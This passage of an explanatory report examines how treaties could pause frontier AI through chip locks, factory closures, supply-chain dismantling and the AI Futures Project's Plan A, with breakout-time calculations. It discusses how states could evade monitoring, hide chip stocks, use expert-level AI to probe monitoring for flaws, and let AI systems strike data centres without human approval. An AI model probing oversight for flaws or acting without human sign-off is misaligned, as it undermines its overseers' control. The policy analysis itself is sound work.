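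In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine several such limits in what they call a Compute Pause Button. Chips would have a built-in ceiling on FLOP, need a licence to run and work together only in fixed groups. They also propose a global register of chips, checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas, because they expect a pause to collapse if it relies on hardware alone.

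A fixed ceiling would weaken as training methods improved, just as a fixed training cap would. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit when a new model matches earlier performance with less computing, so members would need locks they can tighten. Aarne and Petrie also consider locks that members can only loosen, which would protect chip owners from abusive new rules but could not be tightened as methods improved.

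### Which of these mechanisms exist

Companies already sell security modules and tamper-resistant hardware, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan publish security chip designs that anyone can examine. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough for a treaty. Chipmakers rush new products to market and design them to resist attackers much weaker than a government that wants to unlock its own chips.

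The complete systems still exist only as designs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the measures a halt might need by technical readiness. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype and important aspects are still undefined.

| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 |
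|---|---|
| Monitoring or restricting chips through built-in mechanisms | Low |
| Tracking chips through built-in mechanisms | Low |
| Checking that new chips contain the agreed mechanisms | Low |
| Restricting chip-making equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspecting chip factories | Medium |
| Closing chip factories in a way other states can verify | High |
| Detecting the construction of new chip factories | High |

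Some of these grades may be out of date, but the pattern makes sense. A satellite can show that a factory has closed, while a lock on a chip has to withstand years of attack by the government that owns the chip.

States would also have to trust the factories that make the locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 compromised chips, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but poorly against the theft of a powerful model, which might need only one.

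Locks on new chips would not affect the chips already installed. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up only a tenth of total capacity after those two years, but a violator could still have as many of them as before. States would have to gather the old chips and monitor them, destroy them, or wait for them to wear out.

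### Whether to detect violations or block them

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a monitor that only reports violations would probably make an agreement more stable than a lock that blocks them, and they use a simple model to explain why.

Two rival states have an agreement, and each values keeping it at 1. If one cheats, the agreement collapses and both race to build the most powerful AI. Winning the race is worth W, and there is a probability C that the race ends in a catastrophe for both. If there is no catastrophe, the state that cheated first wins with probability p. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth zero. Cheating does not pay as long as

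W × (1 − C) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that the probability of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement is then stable if the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If the probability of catastrophe is above a third, even a state that is certain to win does better by keeping the agreement.

The result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the limit falls from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state might put W as high as 10 if it valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. The limit would then be 11%, and no realistic agreement would meet it. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit would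 fall from 74% to 68%.

The choice between detecting and blocking affects p, because a longer head start gives the violator a better chance of winning. Suppose the other state discovers the violation after two months. If the agreement relies on detection alone, that state can start racing immediately, two months behind. If the agreement relies on locks, that state's own chips are still locked, and if it needs nine months to unlock or replace them, it will be eleven months behind. The violator could make this worse by refusing to sign the updates that other states' chips need.

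Aarne and Petrie think blocking would be more stable in one case, where a state could gain a decisive advantage or do catastrophic damage within hours of breaking the rules. They did not consider this plausible in April 2025.

Aarne and Petrie's argument assumes that states respond to a violation by racing. The four-part test assumes that states try to stop the violation, which they can do without unlocked chips of their own. Being able to race is a useful deterrent if governments mainly fear that a rival will dominate them, but a second racer adds to the danger if they fear that no one could control the resulting AI. Aarne and Petrie also warn that an agreement based on detection leaves large numbers of unrestricted chips in place, so its collapse could start an extremely fast race. The case for blocking therefore seems stronger than their conclusion suggests when a halt is meant to prevent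 superintelligence.

The model can also show whether a state would join in the first place. Assuming W is 1.5, a leading state that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the probability of catastrophe above about 17%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, which Aarne and Petrie cite, the median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. A leading state that put the probability at 5% would stay out unless its rivals offered concessions.

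### How long a lock would delay a breakout

Disabling chips could delay a violator by years or by almost no time. The delay would be longest if the violator had to tamper with each chip by hand. For example, if one technician could unlock one chip a day, a thousand technicians would need 100 days to unlock 100,000 chips and almost three years to unlock a million. These numbers are hypothetical, and no one has published a reliable figure.

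Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a software or firmware flaw that would let a state unlock huge numbers of chips very quickly. A state with a million H100s that found such a flaw could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about 29 days, the same time it would take if the chips had never been locked. The other members might not know about the flaw, so they could believe they had years to respond instead of a month.

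The search for a flaw might take years. But the search needs only a few chips and could easily go unnoticed, in which case it would add as much to the time to detect as to the breakout time.

For these reasons, locks work best as an addition to inspections. Aarne and Petrie expect that inspectors would still need to check for tampering, at least until the technology matured. If the chips were in declared sites, as in MIRI's draft, a violator would have difficulty hiding any work it had to do on them by hand.

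A state could also make new chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be gradual enough for others to react. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and members could deliberately keep the supply chain divided between countries.

### Ways to remove chips

The mildest form of removal is to stop making more chips. Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on making new AI chips, which come from a few dozen advanced factories. Rival states could easily verify that these factories had stopped, without knowing what anyone's existing chips were doing. Barnett and colleagues think one side might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort.

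A moratorium keeps breakout times from shrinking but does not lengthen them. If a state's chip stock grew tenfold in two years, a forbidden training run would take about a tenth as long. Barnett and colleagues thought in 2025 that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips, because the world might not yet have built the necessary hardware. This is much less certain now. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, that hardware may already exist.

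MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out a procedure for a further step, destroying chips, though it does not generally require states to do so. Inspectors would supervise the destruction and certify it. Until they had, even a broken chip would count as a working one, and no one could salvage or resell its parts without permission. If a state violated the treaty, the executive council could make it give up hardware.

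The most drastic proposals also target the factories. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a 2026 plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence while the world keeps building chips. One reader responded by asking why governments that could agree on this would not simply dismantle the supply chain. The reader proposed destroying a large share of existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. The companies' teams would also be split up so that their collective knowledge was lost.

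Lithography machines use light to print circuits on chips. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* notes that each weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Machines this large are much easier to account for than a file of model weights.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an April 2026 essay, suggests that governments compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above market price. It accepts that officials might have to watch former chip engineers in case they secretly started again. But it argues that this would require far less surveillance than governments might resort to later if dangerous AI became cheap enough for many people to build.

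### Would rebuilding really take a decade?

MIRI thinks that replicating the supply chain would probably take more than ten years, even for a technologically advanced country. The reader of *AI 2040* estimates that rebuilding it and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Neither estimate comes with a breakdown, and MIRI warns that the ideas on its page are first drafts that no one should treat as authoritative.

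There are good reasons to expect a long delay. The April essay argues that no single employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best AI chips, knows how to make them, because the knowledge is spread across the whole team. It says this has protected TSMC from the kind of Chinese industrial espionage that succeeded in other industries. The essay also places Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, further behind, but it gives no evidence for this ranking.

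China is the most important test because it has been building its own supply chain under export controls. SMIC has not been able to buy EUV machines, but it makes AI chips for Huawei with older ones. MIRI's draft treaty lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Chinese-designed AI chips, as an example of a cluster that states would have to declare. Ten years is therefore too long an estimate of how long China would need to make AI chips of some kind, though it may still be right for matching TSMC's best chips in large numbers.

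A violator might not need the best chips. Barnett and Scher ask whether using less advanced factories would reduce chip performance by a factor of 1.3 or 5. Even at a factor of 5, a million chips would be equivalent to 200,000 H100s and could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about 145 days. Closing only the factories with EUV machines would not prevent this, so an agreement would have to cover older factories as well.

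Closing older factories would affect many other products. MIRI believes that factories could keep making phone chips while inspectors checked that they made no AI chips. This would be much less disruptive, but a government that seized such a factory could switch it to AI chips much sooner than it could build a new one. The estimate of a decade assumes that the factories and their machines are gone. A reader of the April essay asked whether it really proposed closing TSMC entirely, since it also seemed to expect phone and laptop production to continue.

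Rebuilding would probably be faster than the original development, because some people would remember how to do it. Iran likewise kept its knowledge of advanced centrifuges. The research ban in MIRI's draft, which covers chip-making, would slow a country trying to catch up but would not erase what its engineers already knew.

### A hidden stock when no one else has chips

The AI Futures Project replied to the reader in July 2026 that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as its own plan or better, but it was unsure. Its main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips might give its owner a significant strategic advantage if no one else had chips. The same project would gain its owner little if legal computing were plentiful, because rivals would have far more chips.

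In the reply's example, it is 2040, the economy has recovered from the dismantling, and governments still cannot agree on how to restart AI development safely. A secret project has made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence could follow a few years later.

A tenfold gain over ten years requires progress of 26% a year, and a hundredfold gain requires 58%. Both rates are slower than the 1.9-fold (90%) annual gain in Patel and Han's experiments. With 100,000 H100s, a run that took 290 days at the start would take 29 days after a tenfold gain and about 3 days after a hundredfold gain.

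Destroying everyone else's chips does not change the covert breakout time, because the hidden chips run no faster. But it raises the violator's chance of winning, which is p in Aarne and Petrie's model. If no one detects the project and no one else can race, p is close to 1. With W at 1.5, the agreement is then stable only if each state puts the probability of catastrophe above a third.

The reader thought espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a secret project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. Their threats to do so would be credible because they would already have destroyed their own lithography machines. If discovery always stopped the project, p would be at most 30%, and a state would do worse by cheating if W were 1.5. But it would do better by cheating if winning were worth four times as much as keeping the agreement and the probability of catastrophe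 were 10%. A state might well value being the only one with advanced AI that highly.

MIRI's figures on electricity suggest that such a project would be hard to hide. The military complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado probably has enough diesel generators to run about 10,000 advanced chips, but the generators would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need ten trucks a day, or about 2,900 over a 290-day run. Grid power would avoid the trucks but require large transmission lines, which are also hard to hide.

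The chips would also wear out. The reader believed that most fail after about five years of use, and a secret project could not buy replacements. If that is right, few of the chips that a state hid in 2030 and ran continuously would still work in 2040. A project could make them last longer by running fewer at a time, but this would slow its research.

Even a successful project would still have to use its AI to gain power over other countries. The reader expected this to require new robots, data centres and weapons, which others would notice in a world with little advanced computing. In the world of *AI 2040*, a secret AI could instead help its owner seize part of a huge existing stock of chips and robots. The argument is a good reply to the claim that abundance makes a hidden stock harmless, but it is weaker if a superintelligence could do great damage without building much first.

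The reader also doubted that the United States or China would try, because both would be afraid of AI. Another commenter objected that each could always gain power by developing AI beyond the agreed level, and that if they feared AI more, they would agree on a lower limit and still cheat. Aarne and Petrie's model suggests that "always" is too strong, because a high enough probability of catastrophe makes cheating unattractive even to a country that is certain to win. But the leaders would have to believe the probability was that high, and they might change their minds over several decades.

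The objection shows that finding hidden chips becomes more important as legal ones disappear. It does not show that removal is worse than leaving chips in place, and the AI Futures Project did not say it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5% would be about 30,000. A 10^27 FLOP training run on those chips would take about 2.6 years.

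A state would therefore break out with its hidden chips long before it could rebuild a supply chain. For breakout with hidden chips to take ten years as well, inspectors would have to find all but about 8,000 of each state's hidden H100-equivalents, and methods would have to stop improving.

### Comparing the delays and the costs

The table covers breakouts that start from what a state has declared. In every row, a state with enough hidden chips could break out faster.

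| Measure | What a violator must do before training | Likely delay | What members give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on chips | Defeat the locks or obtain other chips | Almost none to several years | Work that the rules forbid |
| End of chip production | Nothing | None | Growth in AI services |
| Destruction of chips, with factories kept | Make new chips | Shorter than rebuilding the factories too, especially for a state that controls one | Most existing AI services |
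| Destruction of chips, factories and lithography machines | Rebuild the supply chain | Perhaps 10 years or more, but less for weaker chips | AI services and possibly other advanced electronics |

Locks would be by far the cheapest option for chip owners. Aarne and Petrie hope the security measures would add a small amount to the price of a chip, and think even 10% would be acceptable. An H100 cost about $30,000 in mid-2025, so 10% would be $3,000. Buying back a million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, not counting the factories or any extra payment to persuade owners to come forward.

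The effect on markets could be much larger. The reader of *AI 2040* eventually guessed that announcing its less drastic plan would cause a stock-market crash 30 to 50% as large as full dismantling would. Another commenter stressed that a hundred-year delay would prevent far more growth than a ten-year delay.

How much people would lose is also disputed. The April essay argues that reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware would take little from consumers except AI itself, because phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. But more than a billion people use AI services, and the AI Futures Project argues that a deal has much less value if no one uses AI for useful work in the meantime.

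Locks would also let members sign new rules and resume work on the same chips if researchers later showed that AI development was safe. Breakout time does not measure this advantage. After full dismantling, members would face roughly the same ten-year delay as a violator. The reader saw this delay as a benefit because it would give governments time to revive a collapsed agreement. But governments may be reluctant to sign an agreement that requires dismantling if they expect to want the technology back sooner.

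## Plan A: software held back while computing power grows

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's own plan, the United States and China let the world's stock of AI chips grow enormously but hold back the methods for using them, which is close to the opposite of dismantling. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and presents it as a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release on 9 July.

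Plan A doesn't try to stop AI for good, partly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, points out in Astral Codex Ten that the Iran deal barely lasted two years. Companies would keep training better models, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop at about the level of top human experts, and AI systems at that level would spend several years working out how to make a superintelligence safe.

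Most of the improvement would come from more chips. Plan A favors chips over better methods because a hidden project can copy a method but not a stock of chips. More chips also allow large models that reason in readable text, while better methods could produce models that reason in internal numbers no one can follow.

### The timetable

By 2029 the governments in the story have agreed to act. According to the supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan*, large-scale AI research then stops for about six months. The inspection system is ready in 2030, after which the legal compute stock grows quickly.

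| Period | Chips | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | About 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year | Large-scale research stops for about six months |
| 2030 to 2033 | Fivefold growth each year | Both governments raise the ceiling together |
| 2034 to 2039 | Growth of 1.3 to 2 times each year | The ceiling stays near the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times the 2030 stock | Governments hand some powers to AI they trust, and superintelligence follows |

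Even the 2029 stock of 200 million H100s could complete the 10^27 FLOP run from the earlier examples in less than four hours, if the chips could work together without losing efficiency.

The timetable may already be too late. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a co-author writes that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI can do all of an AI company's coding. The scenario starts a year before that point. But Eli Lifland, listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* as one of the six authors, forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, two years before the shutdown in the story.

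### What inspectors would see

About 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors. The summary estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost under $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting the technology ready would take one to two years, while Harack and colleagues estimated five.

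The plan separates data centres into inference sites, which only run approved models, and research sites, which can train new ones. US and Chinese auditors therefore watch research sites much more closely, and no more than about a megabyte of data per second may leave. This limit should make it hard to steal a model's weights. Alexander writes that sending the weights out over the network would take decades, but that depends on their size. At one megabyte per second, a one-petabyte file would take about 32 years and a one-terabyte file less than 12 days. A thief would also have to outbid everyone else who wanted the bandwidth, and anyone could read a public copy of whatever was sent.

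Plan A would make nearly everything else public, including code and training methods. The authors very roughly estimate that 67% of progress in methods would leak to hidden projects under this rule. The figure would be 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave the site or send any information out. The authors still prefer publication because they worry more about governments regulating badly than about hidden projects, and outside experts can only criticise a safety argument if they can see the evidence. More people would also check the records for violations.

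Publication should slow research as well, because a company gains little from inventing a method that its rivals can copy immediately. But in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a podcast host reports that Romeo Dean, another author, accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

### How the growth in chips shortens a breakout

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He is broadly sympathetic to the plan but argues that, if the deal collapsed, the plan would greatly speed up uncontrolled recursive self-improvement to superintelligence.

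Davidson starts from the project's growth figures, which are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The stock grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year after that. Three years at 0.7 add 2.1 orders of magnitude by the start of 2033, a factor of about 126. Another year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2 add 1.9 by 2040, a further factor of about 79. He rounds both factors to 100.

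The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in chips makes the advance about five times as fast. By 2033 chips have increased a hundredfold, or two tenfold steps, so the advance is 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. By 2040 they have increased 10,000-fold, or four steps, so it is 625 times as fast. If the advance would have taken a year in 2030, it takes about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

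The arithmetic is correct, and rounding hardly affects the result. Without rounding, the 2033 figure is 12 days and the 2040 figure is still 14 hours. The assumed growth rate after 2033 matters somewhat more. The 2040 figure is 37 hours at the low end of the project's range and about 5 hours at the high end.

The factor of five matters most, because the calculation applies it four times in a row. Cotra's simple model, in which the pace of discovery depends equally on labour and chips, gives a factor of about 3 if people do the research and 10 if AI does.

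| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in chips | A year's advance at the start of 2033 | A year's advance at the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times (people do the research) | 33 days | Under 4 days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 10 times (AI does the research) | 3 days | Under an hour |

Another assumption is that the violator can use every chip in the world. Davidson gives the 2040 shares of chips as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else, compared with 80%, 8% and 12% before the deal. If the original one-year figure was for a project using the whole US stock of 2030, then in 2040 the United States alone would need about 25 hours to break out and China about 37. China could break out almost as fast as the United States, which it could not have done before the deal.

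The calculation also assumes that more chips speed up every part of the work. Some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a project has, and researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. If just 5% of the original year was spent waiting for such experiments, the advance would take about 30 days in 2033 and 19 in 2040, and could never take less than 18. This assumption seems to be the weakest point in the 14-hour figure, although nobody knows how much of the waiting a very capable AI could avoid.

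Even on the slower figures, other states would have little time to act. Suppose they took a day to detect a violation and waited five more for an explanation, as in the example for MIRI's draft. In 2033, when the unrounded figure is 12 days, they would have about six days left. In 2040, the advance would be finished before the explanation was due.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson argues that if an uncontrolled advance is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But without the plan, a shortage of chips might have prevented a fast advance, leaving the risk of extinction at perhaps 10%. In that case, the plan could create the danger of a fast advance.

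### Methods that everyone can read but no one may use

Publication adds to the problem. Companies in the scenario may research new methods if they publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A ban stops companies from using a method, but by then the method is already public. In one exchange in the AI Futures Project's story, the presidents threaten and bargain until Xi agrees to ban a practice if the United States does too.

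A violator could therefore use all the forbidden methods almost immediately. If together they helped as much as another tenfold increase in chips, the 2033 advance would take about three days instead of 15. Under a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft, the violator would first have to discover the methods. Governments also couldn't undo publication, so if they came to regret it, they could only stop publishing new methods.

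The number of possible violators would also grow during the 2030s, as more companies and countries came to have enough chips and good enough methods for a fast advance. Davidson thinks this would make the pause less stable, because a government that fears a rival's secret project has a reason to start its own first.

### Data centres within the other side's reach

Under Plan A, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia.

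The interview with Kokotajlo describes this as making progress reversible, since the governments would destroy the chips added after the deal began. It also explains the choice of third countries, where a government could destroy a data centre without killing anyone or starting a world war. MIRI's paper mentions similar ideas, but its draft leaves most chips on their owners' territory.

Each country would keep some chips in storage, not covered by this threat, in the same proportions as before the deal. If everything worked, destroying the other chips would return breakout time to roughly its 2030 level, minus any reduction from the published methods.

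Moving the data centres would be a huge construction project. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Mongolia has only about 2 gigawatts of generating capacity, a figure that came from a chatbot. The reply was that AI on this scale needs new power stations wherever it is located, so governments might as well build them in Mongolia. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and 80% of the scenario's 2029 stock is 160 million H100-equivalents. Even if newer chips did the same work with a tenth of the power, those chips would need about 11 gigawatts before cooling, and the stock then grows fivefold a year.

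### Would the threat work?

Davidson doubts that states could detect a violation quickly enough. A delay of several days might be too long, and a violator with millions of expert-level AI systems could use them to look for flaws in the monitoring. He would require AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, though he admits this is tricky because people who strengthen the monitoring also have to study its flaws.

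Destruction might also come too late to matter if the violator had already sent its new models and methods elsewhere. The limit on outgoing data would help. At one megabyte per second, only about 50 gigabytes could leave during a 14-hour advance and about 1.3 terabytes during a 15-day one, so a very fast advance would leave little time to copy a large model. But a written description of a new method takes up almost no space, and a government that had defeated the monitoring might have defeated the limit as well.

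The other side also has to destroy the data centres quickly. The violator could disrupt its rival's armed forces, land troops to defend the sites, or secretly disable the mechanism that stops chips from running without regular messages. Even if the mechanism works, the delay depends on how often the messages come: if they come every six hours, a violator could keep computing for up to six hours after they stop, which is over 40% of a 14-hour advance. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

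More than two powers would complicate this further. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach, and Davidson points out that China and Europe could break the deal together.

He worries most about whether a government would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. If the same logic applied here, China would leave American data centres alone for fear of losing its own, which is the opposite of what the plan needs.

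China would also have a strategic reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States (20% of the world's against 35%). If both sides lost everything except their stored chips, it would have a tenth as much (8% against 80%). Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because factories and robots could quickly build more. Plan A would therefore put the factories and robots within the rival's reach too, and Davidson says these would make up most of the physical economy by then.

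A government might still do it if its leaders were convinced that the alternative was losing control of AI. The plan depends on successive leaders holding that belief through the 2030s and acting on it within days or hours. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would eliminate the delay of a human decision, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies before anyone checked it.

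### How far a hidden project could get

A government could also keep some chips out of the monitored sites from the start. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% range). The estimate assumes that the effort begins a year before the deal and leaves the United States without unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but according to a reply, that figure does not allow for detection.

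Other figures differ. According to a reply in the AI Futures Project's thread, the scenario's branch about a hidden project assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Alexander's figure of 1.5% of chips escaping tracking would be 3 million. These numbers are more consistent than they look, because 0.1% to 1.4% of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 is 200,000 to 2.8 million. That range includes both 500,000 and 1.5 million, and Alexander's figure is just above it.

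One reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in one. The reply was that the hidden project would have far fewer chips. In the open race, about half of the 200 million chips would be used for AI research, 200 times as many as the hidden project's 500,000.

The project's factor of five gives a rough check on this. The table shows how long a hidden project would need to make an advance that takes one year with 100 million chips, if no new methods leaked to it. The last column uses Cotra's model and assumes that people do the research, with equal numbers in the hidden project and the open race.

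| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time at 5 times per tenfold difference | Time in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 41 years | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 19 years | 8 years |
| 2.8 million | 12 years | 6 years |

By the project's own factor, all of these stocks would need more than a decade, even the largest. In Cotra's model, only the smallest would need that long. Leaked methods would shorten all of these times, perhaps by a lot if two-thirds of new methods reach the hidden project. The plan's main protection against leaks is to keep companies from developing many new methods. One reader took the scenario to imply that a hidden project would reach superintelligence around 2044, which is late enough for the plan, but not by much.

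A big discovery could change this. The commenter who quoted the supplement puts the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. If that is right and someone found a method as efficient as the brain, a project with 1.5 million H100s would have the computing power of 1.5 million brains. The commenter also asked what would stop a secret project from recreating methods that everyone else had agreed not to use.

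The AI Futures Project expects governments to be very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, thanks to lie detectors and better ways to verify AI work without revealing secrets. It is less sure about detection without those tools, but thinks governments would still very likely find a project of this size. In a reply elsewhere in the thread, the project puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI stays at the level of top human experts. It says the case for the plan does not depend on them, though trust in the search for hidden chips seems to, at least partly.

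Growth also makes small monitoring errors more serious. Another reader quotes the plan's standard as "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". In 2040, when the stock is 10,000 times as large as in 2030, the unverified 0.1% would be ten times the world's entire 2030 stock. Much of that might be inside declared data centres and easy to shut down. But the estimates of 500,000 or 1.5 million hidden chips cover only what a state diverts at the start, not what it could divert later from a much larger supply.

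### Freezing hardware first

Davidson would rather restrict computing power first. Governments would ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, then let software improve slowly. An uncontrolled advance would then have far fewer chips to run on.

His main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. If better software proved too dangerous, governments could let companies build more chips, although this would take time. If they started by allowing more chips and then found they could not detect violations fast enough, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that people had come to rely on.

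Breakout time would keep shrinking under a hardware freeze, because legal models would still improve and a violator would start closer to superintelligence each year. Hidden projects would also gain more, because they can copy software. To counter this, Davidson suggests tighter security, a preference for methods that work only on very large numbers of chips, and software that runs badly on any hardware except the legal projects' own. He also accepts that models with readable reasoning are probably safer, but says that people will eventually have to learn to control models without it. He is unsure which approach is better but leans towards starting with software.

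*Additional research for Plan A* lists a version that mainly limits chips among the scenarios worth writing, and says it may be easier to enforce. A commenter cited hidden projects as another argument for that version. The reply was that they are an argument against it, because methods spread to hidden projects and chips don't. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that helped to produce the scenario, favours tight limits on the supply of chips and thinks these could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

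The difficulty of enforcing limits on software may be the best argument for Davidson's side. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Its model seems slightly smarter afterwards, but the standard tests don't show any improvement. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique, and no government wants a crisis over it. The reader doubted that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two, and had more confidence in their ability to control chips, factories and lithography machines. If that is right, companies under Plan A would have thousands of times more chips by 2040, and their methods would have improved at no less than half the usual speed.

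## Li Gan's model: how growing computing power shortens the time to respond

Plan A would let chips accumulate for years while governments hold back the methods for using them. Any pause that lets countries keep installing chips does the same on a smaller scale. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that this unused computing power could lead to a very fast advance once an agreement ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the effect of this computing power while an agreement is still in force. Gan finds that two countries can comply fully with a pause and stay exactly as far apart in capability while the time each has to respond to cheating keeps shrinking.

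Work on verification often stops at detection. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, does not specify what response should follow once inspectors detect a violation. In Gan's model, detection is useful only if it comes early enough for the other country to act on it.

### A leader, a follower and a pause

The model covers the period from when an AI can fully automate the engineering work behind AI models to when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period and assumes that it lasts 18 months for a country going at full speed.

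A country's research speed depends on its models and its chips. With the same chips, models at the second milestone make research ten times as fast as models at the first. Quadrupling the chips used for research doubles its speed. A country's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, which doubles research speed even if the models stay the same.

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances by doing its own research and by copying what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. The follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed for the same capability and date, so copying accounts for 81% of its progress at first.

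If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it needs longer than six months to catch up. A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, shows why. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month, and copying closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower begins at 16.7 units a month, fast enough to close the gap in six months if it could keep that up. When 50 units remain, copying adds only 6.6 units a month and the total is 10. Near the end the follower has little more than its own 3.4 units. The time to catch up is

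catch-up time = ln(1 + copying / own research) / share of the gap copied each month

where copying and own research are the two speeds at the start. Here that is ln(1 + 13.3/3.4) / 0.133, or about 12 months.

Gan's full model also gives 12 months, but only because Gan chose its parameters to match the AI Futures Project's estimates. The project estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. The 81% share for copying makes these two estimates consistent, but no one has measured it.

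The new result concerns a pause in which both countries stop research on capabilities but continue research on safety and keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. After two years, its own research is four times as fast as at the start, but the catch-up time has only about halved because, in the model, more chips do not speed up copying.

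A fixed deadline for detecting cheating therefore becomes too long partway through. Suppose negotiators require inspectors to detect cheating within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors notice ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they noticed.

Short pauses would avoid this problem, but they achieve less. In Gan's simulations, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month mutual pause with safety research lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country completes the takeoff period. If the other country also completes it, the probability is 79% even with a 24-month pause.

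### How much monitoring would deter cheating

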